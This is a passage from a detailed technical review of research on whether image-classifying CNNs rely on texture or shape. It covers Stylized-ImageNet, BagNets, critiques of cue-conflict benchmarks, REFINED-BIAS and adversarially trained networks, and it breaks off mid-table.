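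Geirhos and colleagues also created conflicts without style transfer by filling silhouettes with texture photographs, rotated to ten angles for variety. Thirty-two observers again preferred shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these pictures than on the stylised ones, so its size depends a good deal on how the conflict is made. Geirhos and colleagues consider this experiment hard to interpret because the boundary between texture and shape is less clear in the filled silhouettes.

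### Building Stylized-ImageNet

In the second half of the paper, the researchers test whether the preference for texture comes from the design of CNNs or from their training pictures. They built Stylized-ImageNet, a training set in which texture doesn't help identify the object, by applying Huang and Belongie's AdaIN to both the training and validation sets of ImageNet and keeping the original labels. The styles came from Painter by Numbers, a Kaggle collection of about 79,000 paintings. The researchers excluded paintings smaller than 224 × 224 pixels, cropped the rest to squares, and picked one at random for each photograph.

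Because the painting is chosen at random, its colours and brushstrokes carry no information about the label. A network can lower its training error only by using what survives of the photograph, which is mostly contours. In the *Stylized ImageNet* code repository, Geirhos writes that global shapes stay "(more or less) intact" while local textures are heavily distorted.

The training and validation pictures in SIN take their styles from the same paintings, and each painting was used for about 16 of the 1.28 million training pictures. Testing a SIN-trained network on SIN therefore shows how it handles new photographs but not new styles.

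### Training and testing on each set

Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN), then tested each on both sets, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. The ImageNet-trained network scored 92.9% on ImageNet and 16.4% on SIN. The SIN-trained network scored 79.0% on SIN and 82.6% on ImageNet, so it did better on ordinary pictures even though it had not trained on them.

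Geirhos and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as evidence that features learned from shape transfer to ordinary photographs, while features learned from texture do not transfer to stylised ones. The argument is weaker because, according to their appendix, all their SIN networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which gave better results than starting from scratch. The network that scored 82.6% had therefore been trained on ordinary photographs before any stylised ones. The 60 passes through SIN that followed, at a high learning rate, probably overwrote much of what it had learned, but some of its accuracy on photographs may remain from the ImageNet training.

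Training on SIN raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. Those images were made with the slower algorithm, so the network had not simply adapted to the quirks of AdaIN. The SIN-trained network also gave more shape answers on the filled silhouettes, which involve no style transfer. These results were the paper's main evidence that the architecture allows a shape preference and that the texture preference came from the training data. They do not establish that the new preference is for *global* shape, and Doshi and colleagues later found that stylised training hardly improves recognition that depends on how parts are arranged.

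### Accuracy, object detection and noise

Geirhos and colleagues then compared four training schedules for ResNet-50. In the last, they trained the network on SIN and ImageNet together, then on ImageNet alone. They called the resulting model Shape-ResNet.

| Training data | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 | Detection, PASCAL VOC | Detection, MS COCO | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.9% | 70.7 | 52.3 | 76.7 |
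| SIN | 60.2% | 82.6% | 70.6 | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| SIN + ImageNet | 74.6% | 92.1% | 74.0 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| SIN + ImageNet, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 76.7% | 93.3% | 75.1 | 55.2 | 73.8 |

An object detector must draw a box around each object as well as name it. The researchers used ResNet-50 as the front end of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, and scored it by mean average precision, where higher is better and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. PASCAL VOC and MS COCO are photograph collections with these boxes marked. Corruption error is a network's error on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better. ImageNet-C is a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet pictures.

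Training on SIN alone lowered top-1 accuracy by 16 points but left detection almost unchanged. Shape-ResNet beat the ordinary network on every measure in the table, by 0.6 points on top-1 accuracy, 4.4 on PASCAL VOC detection and 2.9 on MS COCO detection. These gains on ordinary photographs from training on stylised images were attractive at the time because they suggested that learning about shape was useful in general.

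However, Shape-ResNet also had far more training than the ordinary ResNet-50, which was a standard downloaded model with no extra training. Shape-ResNet started from ImageNet weights, made 45 passes through a combined set twice the size of ImageNet, and then made 60 more passes through ImageNet. A fair test of the 0.6 points would need a network trained for just as long on ordinary photographs, which the comparison does not include. The same doubt applies to the detection gains, though they are larger.

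The robustness results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. In one experiment the researchers distorted pictures with increasing strength by adding noise, lowering the contrast or filtering them. The SIN-trained network lost less accuracy than the ordinary one under nearly all of these distortions and came close to human performance, although it had never trained on any of them. The exception was low-pass filtering, which blurs a picture. The researchers suggest that paintings contain a lot of high-frequency detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

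The same weakness appears on ImageNet-C. Training on SIN alone lowered the error for Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2, but raised it for zoom blur from 79.9 to 90.9 and for brightness changes from 56.6 to 79.0. Overall it was slightly worse than ordinary training. Training on both sets together gave the lowest average error, 69.3, and improved 13 of the 15 corruption types. The final round of ImageNet training produced the most accurate network but reversed more than half of that gain in robustness.

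Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to greater reliance on shape, since noise or snow destroys fine texture but leaves an object's outline relatively stable. Their experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation, that training on any large and varied set of distorted images makes a network more robust. Mummadi and colleagues later found that a higher shape bias did not imply greater robustness to corruption.

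### Other training choices that shift the bias

If the training data produces the texture bias, changes other than stylisation should affect it too. Hermann and colleagues tested this by changing how the training photographs were cropped. Standard training cuts a random piece from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. They suspected that this makes texture the more dependable cue, because a small piece of a cat photograph often contains fur but not the whole cat. When they trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

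They then added colour distortion, blur and noise to the training pictures, and used only crops covering at least 64% of the image. With stronger distortion and three times as much training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention hardly changed the shape bias, which was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% without. These results support Geirhos and colleagues' main point that the bias comes largely from training. They also show that "training data" has to include how researchers crop and distort the photographs, as well as the photographs themselves.

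Geirhos and colleagues measured a shape bias of 42.9% for AlexNet. On the same images, Hermann and colleagues got 28.2% for an AlexNet they had trained with random crops, and 37.5% with central crops. The two papers' AlexNets differed in training and slightly in design, and either difference could have contributed to the gap. A figure for "AlexNet" or "ResNet-50" therefore describes one trained copy, and small differences between architectures in the table of cue-conflict results may not mean much.

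A network can favour shape over texture and still classify SIN images poorly. The network with 62.2% shape bias had a top-5 accuracy on SIN of only 28.4%, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary network that Hermann and colleagues trained and 79.0% for the ResNet-50 trained on SIN. Much of the gain in SIN accuracy from training on SIN therefore probably comes from exposure to stylised images, in addition to any change in shape bias.

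Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks that classify images by texture still encode shape. They froze an ImageNet-trained network and trained a linear classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer to name either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image. For ResNet-50, the classifier named the shape correctly 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%, where chance was 6.25%. For AlexNet, the figures were 77.9% and 65.6%. Both networks had therefore extracted a good deal of shape information that their final answers did not use, which fits Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary CNNs give shape little weight.

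### BagNets: networks that cannot use global shape

The accuracy of ordinary networks on SIN is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which cues they use. BagNets are a useful comparison because their design restricts the cues they can use. Brendel and Bethge, who worked in the same research group, made them from ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 3 × 3 filter combines each position with its neighbours, so stacking many of them gives the top layers information from most of the picture. A 1 × 1 filter uses only one position, so with few 3 × 3 filters left, each unit in the top layer receives information only from a 9-, 17- or 33-pixel window.

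Because the network only averages the evidence from these windows, a researcher can trace exactly how much each one added to the final score. The evidence was often sensible, such as eyes, legs and beaks for animals, but not always. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish and one of ImageNet's classes, from human fingers against a greenish background, because people often photograph themselves holding up their catch. The BagNet with 33-pixel windows labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of a green cucumber in the shot. VGG-16 also misclassified that picture, though possibly for a different reason.

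Brendel and Bethge reported that the 33-pixel version had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. The 17-pixel version reached 80.5%, even though it ignores layout and uses windows less than a tenth as wide as the picture. That is about the level of AlexNet, which had started the deep learning boom in vision only a few years earlier. These results showed that much of ImageNet can be classified without global shape, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a network recognises whole objects.

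Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on both sets. The scores below are top-5 accuracy, and the first ones differ slightly from those Brendel and Bethge reported.

| Network | Train ImageNet, test ImageNet | Train ImageNet, test SIN | Train SIN, test SIN | Train SIN, test ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
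| BagNet, 17-pixel windows | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

The third column of scores is the most useful because the BagNets there were trained on stylised images and could learn whatever local cues those images contain. The 9-pixel version still fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% on SIN, while ResNet-50, trained in the same way, fell only from 92.9% to 79.0%. Stylisation therefore removes most of the information a small window can use, and unfamiliar images cannot explain the BagNet's drop.

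But stylisation does not remove all class information from small patches. The BagNet with 33-pixel windows still reached 48.9%, whereas five random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one 0.5% of the time. The remaining information is presumably in short contours and parts of objects. ResNet-50's 79.0% is good evidence that it combines information over more than 33 pixels, but it may be combining an eye with a nearby ear rather than using the whole outline of the cat. SIN therefore tests whether a model uses cues larger than a small window, but not specifically whether it uses global shape.

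### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

A BagNet shows how well a network can classify images using only small details, but it doesn't show whether ordinary networks work the same way. Brendel and Bethge's texturised images suggested that VGG-16 does. Their method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, so they needed other tests for those families.

A BagNet adds up the evidence from separate parts of a picture. A picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, since the missing frame and saddle make no difference to how it scores the wheels. Hiding several well-separated parts of a picture must therefore change a BagNet's score by exactly the sum of the changes from hiding each part alone. Brendel and Bethge tested whether this holds for ordinary networks by greying out patches that covered about a quarter of the picture,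 first one at a time and then all together. For VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks, such as ResNets, showed more interaction between distant parts.

In the other test, the researchers checked whether ordinary networks need the same windows. They used a BagNet to find the 100 most important 8 × 8 patches in each picture, covering about an eighth of its area, and greyed them out. ResNet-50's average confidence in its leading class was then 26% when the patches came from the 17-pixel BagNet. It was 38% when they came from the best of four standard methods for finding important regions, even though those methods used ResNet-50 itself to choose the patches and the BagNet did not. The windows important to the BagNet were therefore important to ResNet-50 too. This does not show that the two networks combine them in the same way, because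 a network that recognises whole cats would also become less confident if the eyes were hidden.

Brendel and Bethge concluded that many ImageNet networks at least in part use a strategy similar to a BagNet's. The evidence is good for VGG-16, which passed all three tests, but weaker for the deeper networks. Most later studies use ResNet-50, so a result for VGG-16 should not be assumed to apply to it.

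### Checking the distortions against a known answer

BagNets are also useful for checking the tests themselves, because a BagNet cannot use any arrangement of parts wider than its window. It should therefore do badly on any test that requires global shape, even after training on similar pictures. If it does well, local details are enough to pass the test.

Hermann and colleagues trained networks directly on the cue-conflict images, some to name the shape and others to name the texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 could learn either task. The BagNet with 17-pixel windows learned the texture more accurately than the shape, which suggests that naming the shapes in these images requires information from larger regions. The researchers found the same with images of large letters made of small copies of another letter, where the large letter is the shape by construction.

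The check applies to measurements inside a network too. Islam and colleagues estimated how many of the 2,048 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 encode shape and how many encode texture. They rendered each photograph in a set in five textures, which gave pairs of images with the same shape and pairs with the same texture. A layer gets a higher shape count when its units respond more alike to images with the same shape, and the texture count works the same way. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 349 shape units and 692 texture units, while one trained on SIN had 536 and 477. Shape-ResNet, with 376 and 640, was much closer to the ordinary network.

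For the BagNet with 9-pixel windows, the method gave 276 shape units and 841 texture units. This network cannot respond to any contour longer than nine pixels, so its 276 shape units must reflect tiny pieces of edge or the way the method divides up the units. The ordinary ResNet-50 has 349 shape units, only 73 more, so its count is not solid evidence that it represents the shapes of objects.

A BagNet cannot use global shape, but it can use any mixture of texture, colour and local shape. If it succeeds on a test, we know that local information was enough, but not which kind. If it fails, another local model might still have succeeded, so Brendel and Bethge treat BagNet scores as a lower bound on what small windows can achieve. A network that could use only global shape would be a more useful control for testing stylised pictures, but neither paper had one.

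## What the cue-conflict images contain

A shape bias of 22% is easy to interpret only if each cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, and both are about equally easy to recognise. Geirhos and colleagues made sure that their four networks recognised every source photograph, but nobody checked the 1,280 images that the style-transfer algorithm made from them. In March 2026, Kim and colleagues examined those images and found problems with both the images and the way researchers score them.

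### Contours in the texture, and few outlines in the shape

Kim and colleagues found that performance on the shape cue tracked performance on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. The "shape" in these images therefore seems to consist mainly of lines, including lines inside the object, rather than the overall outline. This is plausible because style transfer covers the object and the background with the same texture, whereas a silhouette shows a filled object on an empty background. A network with a high shape bias may be good at picking out edges without recognising whole outlines.

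Conversely, the texture cue carries contours. Burgert and colleagues give the example of a boat combined with a chair texture, which adds colour and pieces of chair outlines. A network that classifies the image as a chair may be responding to those local shapes rather than to a surface pattern.

The choice of categories probably made this leakage worse. The 16 categories came from an earlier study of how people and networks cope with degraded pictures. Kim and colleagues point out that large, rigid objects with clear outlines suited that purpose, but that the plain metal of a car or a boat does little to identify the class. Geirhos and colleagues often worked around this by using pictures of many such objects side by side, which produced many of the stray contours.

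### People recognise the shapes much better than the textures

Kim and colleagues also ran an online survey in which 22 people named both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. Before starting, the participants saw three ordinary photographs of every class. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time.

The participants also disagreed with one another about the textures. Kim and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

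$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If the raters used all 16 categories equally often, chance agreement would be 1/16, and two raters would have given the same answer for about three quarters of the shapes but only about a third of the textures.

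The 42% is much higher than the 14.2% that Hermann and colleagues calculated for Geirhos and colleagues' observers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and had not seen example photographs of the textures. Both studies still found the texture much harder for people to identify than the shape.

### The texture also covers the background

For networks, the imbalance probably favours texture instead of shape. The texture fills the whole image, while the shape occupies only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this makes texture answers more likely because CNNs pool local evidence from every position.

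Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this by changing only the area around the object in the original cue-conflict images and running a standard ResNet-50 on the results. The first two columns below, calculated from their figures, give the share of all images to which the network assigned the shape's class or the texture's class.

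| Change to the images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 52% | 21.4% |
| Landscape behind the object | 32% | 26% | 55.2% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 87.7% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 38% | 5% | 89.1% |

Removing the texture from the background more than halved the texture answers and tripled the shape answers. The network's weights were the same throughout, so its shape bias of 21% depends as much on these particular images as on the network. Besides weakening the texture, though, the white background restores a sharp outline that the original images lacked. The effect was smaller but still large with a landscape behind the object.

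Wolff and Wolff also trained a ResNet-18 on artificial pictures, each containing two simple features chosen from three shapes, three textures and four colours. When a picture combined features from different classes, the network tended to follow the one that covered more pixels. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preference, and no type of feature had an advantage apart from its size.

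Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background texture to white in six steps. Using a method borrowed from studies of children, they tested whether a network's internal representation of an image was closer to that of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched images by shape only 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white one. Vision transformers reached 70–80%.

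But a ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly preferred the shape match. Two objects that fill exactly the same pixels may have similar representations for that reason alone. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and every network still chose shape more often than chance. They found a very similar pattern for the networks trained with labels when they used the original classification procedure, so the effect of the background does not depend on the similarity test.

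### What the ratio and the answer list hide

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues rounded the weights of ResNets more and more coarsely, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. The rounding is unlikely to have made the networks better at recognising shape. The ratio can rise because texture recognition worsens faster than shape recognition.

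Their other objection is to the short list of 16 categories. If the network's top label for a furry-looking truck is "velvet", the procedure discards it and uses whichever of the 16 categories scores highest. When every label was allowed, the average share of shape answers fell from 20% to 4%, so most of the apparent recognition of shape came from the short list.

The averages for shape and texture answers imply that the short list raises shape bias from 16% to 40%, which is hard to reconcile with the scores of individual networks. Across the 14 CNNs that Kim and colleagues list, shape bias averages 17% with all labels and 19% with the 16 categories. For one network with strong adversarial training, it fell from 90% to 74%. The short list clearly inflates accuracy, but its effect on shape bias seems to vary from network to network and is often small.

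### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Each image contains only one cue, so the cues do not conflict. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and dishrag.

Kim and colleagues define shape as non-repeating geometric structure, which includes both the outline and distinctive local parts. To make a shape image, they separate the object from its background, blur its interior to suppress the texture, and draw the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, excluding its boundary, and rearrange them without leaving a visible grid. They then remove unsatisfactory images by hand. In a survey of 66 people, accuracy was 99% on the shape images and 87% on the texture images, with kappas of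 0.98 and 0.80.

The score is the sensitivity described earlier, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct label, calculated separately for the shape images and the texture images. If a network ranks the correct label first, second and tenth on three shape images, its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. If it ranks the correct label fourth, fifth and twentieth on three texture images, its texture sensitivity is (0.25 + 0.2 + 0.05)/3, or 0.17. Kim and colleagues also report a shape preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, here 0.53/0.70, or 76%. This ratio has the same weakness as shape bias, so the two sensitivities are more informative.

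### How the comparison of networks changes

The table shows some of the results. All the networks are ResNet-50s apart from the BagNet.

| Network | Shape bias, cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet together | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Shape-ResNet (the same, then ImageNet alone) | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
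| Modern recipe that blends and cuts up training pictures | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 7% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 goes from a strong texture preference to an even balance between texture and shape. The network with strong adversarial training looks by far the most shape-based on the cue-conflict images, but it is worse than the ordinary network at recognising either cue alone. The modern recipe gives a slightly lower shape bias than ordinary training and much better recognition of both cues. The BagNet's shape sensitivity is close to zero, as expected for a network that cannot use long contours.

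On the cue-conflict images, higher ImageNet accuracy is associated with a preference for texture among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but with a preference for shape among networks that have different designs and similar training. REFINED-BIAS removes this contradiction, since higher accuracy is associated with a preference for shape in both comparisons.

Kim and colleagues' main evidence that their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, is better comes from five families of training methods. They expected four to increase shape preference and adversarial training to have no effect. REFINED-BIAS gave the expected result for all five, while the cue-conflict images did so only for the methods that distort texture. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the expectations are disputed. Zhang and Zhu, for example, had concluded from stylised and shuffled photographs that adversarial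 training makes networks rely more on shape. Two of the families also contain only three networks each.

The results also depend on the choice of classes. When the researchers repeated the test on classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. They take this as a reason to use only distinctive classes, but it could equally mean that the results apply to objects with distinctive shapes and textures, such as hourglasses and strawberries, and not to most objects.

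### The case for the original design

White lines on a black background look very different from the photographs the networks trained on. Geirhos and colleagues turned to cue conflict because their own edge drawings had this problem. A cat with elephant skin is at least a full-colour picture with detail everywhere. Kim and colleagues reply that networks recognise their isolated-cue images more accurately than earlier ones, which suggests that unfamiliarity reduces accuracy less. It may still reduce it somewhat, and it may affect the line drawings more than the texture patches.

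The forced choice also measures which cue wins when both are present, at least when the texture covers the whole picture. Tests of separate cues cannot measure this. The network trained with the modern recipe recognises shapes very well from lines alone, but when shape and texture disagree, 80% of its matching answers still follow the texture. Both results can be right because the first measures only what the network can recognise.

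People and networks also classified the same images using the same 16 options. Choosing among 1,000 labels would have been much harder, so letting networks use all of them describes their own behaviour better but makes the comparison with people less fair.

### Which findings hold up

The finding that the networks' errors follow the texture is well supported. It is based on counts of answers rather than on the ratio, and even with every label allowed, the networks matched the texture about five times as often as the shape. Leaked contours do affect how to interpret the finding, because some of the answers that matched the texture may be responses to local shape.

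The gap between people and networks also remains, but its reported size is unreliable. People in the online survey named 78% of the shapes, far more than the networks did under either answer list. But the contrast between 96% and 22% shape bias depends on textures that people could hardly identify and that networks received in the background as well as on the object. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) reused 240 of the images with children and adults, and even the youngest children mostly answered with the shape. This strengthens the human result, but the textures were no easier to recognise.

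Training on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet together improves shape recognition from 0.56 to 0.73 on REFINED-BIAS. Shape-ResNet keeps most of that gain, although its shape bias is almost the same as the ordinary network's.

Cue-conflict rankings are most reliable when the networks differ a lot, and much less reliable for small differences between training methods for one design, such as 20% against 22%. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, scored 43 models on separate shape and texture versions of ImageNet photographs, made without a neural network. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.905 with the cue-conflict ranking. They made the texture versions by filling irregular cells with random pieces of the photograph, a method they chose after comparing several. With ordinary patch-shuffling on an 8 ×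 8 grid, the correlation was only 0.268. Accuracy on the shape versions alone gave a correlation of 0.925, so the cue-conflict ranking may mostly reflect how well a model recognises objects once their texture is smoothed away.

Two of the original authors, Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos, defend the main finding in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). They cite a 2021 reassessment of 52 networks, in which some newer ones had a stronger shape bias but were still substantially more texture-biased than people. They also accept that recent models rely increasingly on shape. Their review came before Kim and colleagues' work.

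Kayyam's *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026) is the strongest recent defence, though Kayyam agrees that texture in the background was a flaw. Kayyam trained small networks on 28-pixel pictures of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, with the texture only on the object. When Kayyam reversed the pairing, the networks followed the texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam attributes this to convolution, but the networks without convolutions also did better with texture alone. Wolff and Wolff's results suggest that the networks instead favour texture because the stripes cover the whole square, while its shape is visible only at the edge.

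## Adversarially trained networks under both distortions

A network that depends more on shape than another should do better on stylised pictures and worse on shuffled ones. In 2019, Zhang and Zhu tested the same networks on both distortions to find out whether adversarial training, a defence against deliberately misleading inputs, changes which cues a CNN uses. They concluded that it makes CNNs less biased towards texture and more reliant on shape. The two scores did move in opposite directions, as this predicts. However, they also tested a less accurate ordinary network as a control, and its results explain part of the drop on shuffled pictures.

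### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces each training picture with a copy that an algorithm has changed slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible. The network learns to label these copies correctly, so changes too small for a person to notice are less likely to make it mislabel a picture.

As a formula, the training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

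where x is a picture, y its label, δ the change, ε the limit on the size of the change, f the network and ℓ its error. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside is ordinary training on the attacked pictures.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attack may change each pixel value by at most ε, usually a few of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a strong attack in many small steps, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step.

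### Eleven networks and a control

Zhang and Zhu made stylised and shuffled test pictures from two datasets. Caltech-256 has 30,607 photographs, and they set aside a fifth of them for testing. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training pictures each. They enlarged its pictures from 64 pixels wide to 224. They trained a ResNet-18 in eleven ways on each dataset, always starting from weights trained on ImageNet, and used no distorted test pictures in training.

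Nine of the eleven networks were adversarially trained. Four used PGD with ℓ∞ limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps, three used PGD with ℓ2 limits of 4, 8 and 12, and two used FGSM with limits of 4 and 8. The tenth was an ordinary network.

The eleventh network was the control, an ordinary network that the researchers left underfitted so that its clean accuracy would be similar to that of some adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal photographs, and a less accurate network might lose more on any damaged picture, perhaps because it classified the originals by a narrower margin. On Caltech-256, the underfitted network was no more resistant to attack than the ordinary one. A strong PGD attack reduced the accuracy of both to 0%, while the strongest ℓ∞ network kept 31.16%.

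### Results on Caltech-256

The table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy on distorted versions of the pictures that each network had classified correctly when clean.

| Network | Clean | Stylised | 2 × 2 shuffle | 4 × 4 shuffle | 8 × 8 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.32% | 16.83% | 84.76% | 51.50% | 10.84% |
| Underfitted | 69.04% | 9.75% | 75.59% | 33.41% | 6.03% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 1 | 79.11% | 22.07% | 78.11% | 35.03% | 8.42% |
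| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 2 | 76.51% | 21.89% | 74.25% | 30.77% | 9.00% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 4 | 72.22% | 21.10% | 68.54% | 26.45% | 8.18% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 8 | 66.41% | 19.75% | 58.13% | 20.14% | 7.70% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 4 | 74.12% | 22.53% | 69.65% | 28.21% | 7.72% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 8 | 69.75% | 21.62% | 63.36% | 22.19% | 8.48% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 12 | 65.24% | 20.14% | 58.25% | 21.03% | 7.85% |
| FGSM, limit 4 | 73.91% | 21.99% | 70.50% | 28.41% | 6.03% |
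| FGSM, limit 8 | 70.88% | 21.23% | 64.48% | 22.94% | 8.07% |

All nine adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one on stylised pictures and worse on 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 shuffles. The gains on stylised pictures were small, and even the best network misclassified more than three quarters of these pictures.

On the 4 × 4 shuffle, the strongest ℓ∞ network scored 31.36 points below the ordinary network. The underfitted network, which had no adversarial training, scored 18.09 points below the ordinary network. Lower accuracy alone may therefore account for about 58% of the ℓ∞ network's gap, leaving 13.27 points that need another explanation. On the 2 × 2 shuffle, the underfitted network's gap was about a third of the ℓ∞ network's.

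On stylised pictures, adversarial training raised the score from 16.83% to 19.75%, about twice the 9.75% scored by an ordinary network underfitted to similar accuracy. This is better evidence of a change in cues than the shuffling results, because lower clean accuracy would be expected to reduce the score.

Stylised scores depended little on the amount of adversarial training. The mildest ℓ∞ limit, a single brightness step, gave a score of 22.07%, and larger limits gave slightly lower ones. Shuffled scores kept falling as the limit rose, but so did clean accuracy. To roughly separate the effect of adversarial training from that of lower accuracy, one can draw a straight line between the ordinary and underfitted networks and read off the 4 × 4 score it predicts for a given clean accuracy. The ℓ∞ networks with limits of 1 and 8 scored 11 and 10 points below this prediction, and the shortfall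 across all nine networks was between 8 and 13 points. A line through two networks is a crude guide, but it suggests that adversarial training reduces tolerance of shuffling by a fairly constant amount, and that the further drop at larger limits mostly reflects lower accuracy.

### Tiny ImageNet and the finest grid

Scores on shuffled pictures fell faster on Tiny ImageNet, where the control also gave a different answer.

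| Network | Clean | Stylised | 2 × 2 shuffle | 4 × 4 shuffle | 8 × 8 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.02% | 7.25% | 66.73% | 24.87% | 4.48% |
| Underfitted | 60.35% | 7.16% | 59.22% | 23.62% | 4.38% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit 8 | 54.42% | 18.81% | 41.08% | 16.05% | 6.83% |

Zhang and Zhu attribute the faster fall to resolution. Enlarging a 64-pixel picture to 224 pixels adds no detail, so a tile from a 4 × 4 grid holds only 16 × 16 original pixels, and one from an 8 × 8 grid holds 8 × 8. Few objects are recognisable from a piece that small. Their main text mislabels the 2 × 2 scores of the ordinary networks, 84.76% and 66.73%, as "Patch-shuffle 1", but the appendix tables give the correct grid.

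On the 4 × 4 shuffle of Tiny ImageNet, the underfitted control scored only 1.25 points below the ordinary network, while the strongest ℓ∞ network scored 8.82 points below it. Lower accuracy therefore explains about 14% of the gap, compared with 58% on Caltech-256. Adversarial training itself lowered the strongest network's score by about 8 points on Tiny ImageNet and 13 on Caltech-256, relative to the control. The gain on stylised pictures was also larger on Tiny ImageNet, where the score rose from 7% to 19% and the control's score did not change.

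All the networks score about equally poorly at 8 × 8. The eleven scores lie between 6% and 11% on Caltech-256 and between 4% and 8% on Tiny ImageNet. Random guessing would give about 0.4% and 0.5%, so the tiles carry some class information, but too little to show differences between networks. Errors caused by the seams probably also help hide these differences. On Tiny ImageNet the order reverses, with the ordinary network scoring below all nine adversarially trained ones. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions from a grid this fine, since the reversal on its own would suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely less on shape.

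### Saturation and frequency filters

Zhang and Zhu added a third distortion, saturation, which pushes every pixel value towards black or white. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a saturation level p, the new value is

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 2 the picture does not change. A slightly bright pixel with v = 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.998 at p = 1024, where the picture consists almost entirely of extreme values. Most fine shading disappears and the main contours become sharper. Levels below 2 push every pixel towards mid-grey.

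They also filtered the Caltech-256 images by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A low-pass filter keeps only gradual changes, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps only rapid ones, such as fine detail and sharp edges. A third filter removes frequencies at random.

| Test | Ordinary | Underfitted | Adversarially trained (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
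| Saturation 1024, Caltech-256 | 20.03% | 23.08% | 51.91% |
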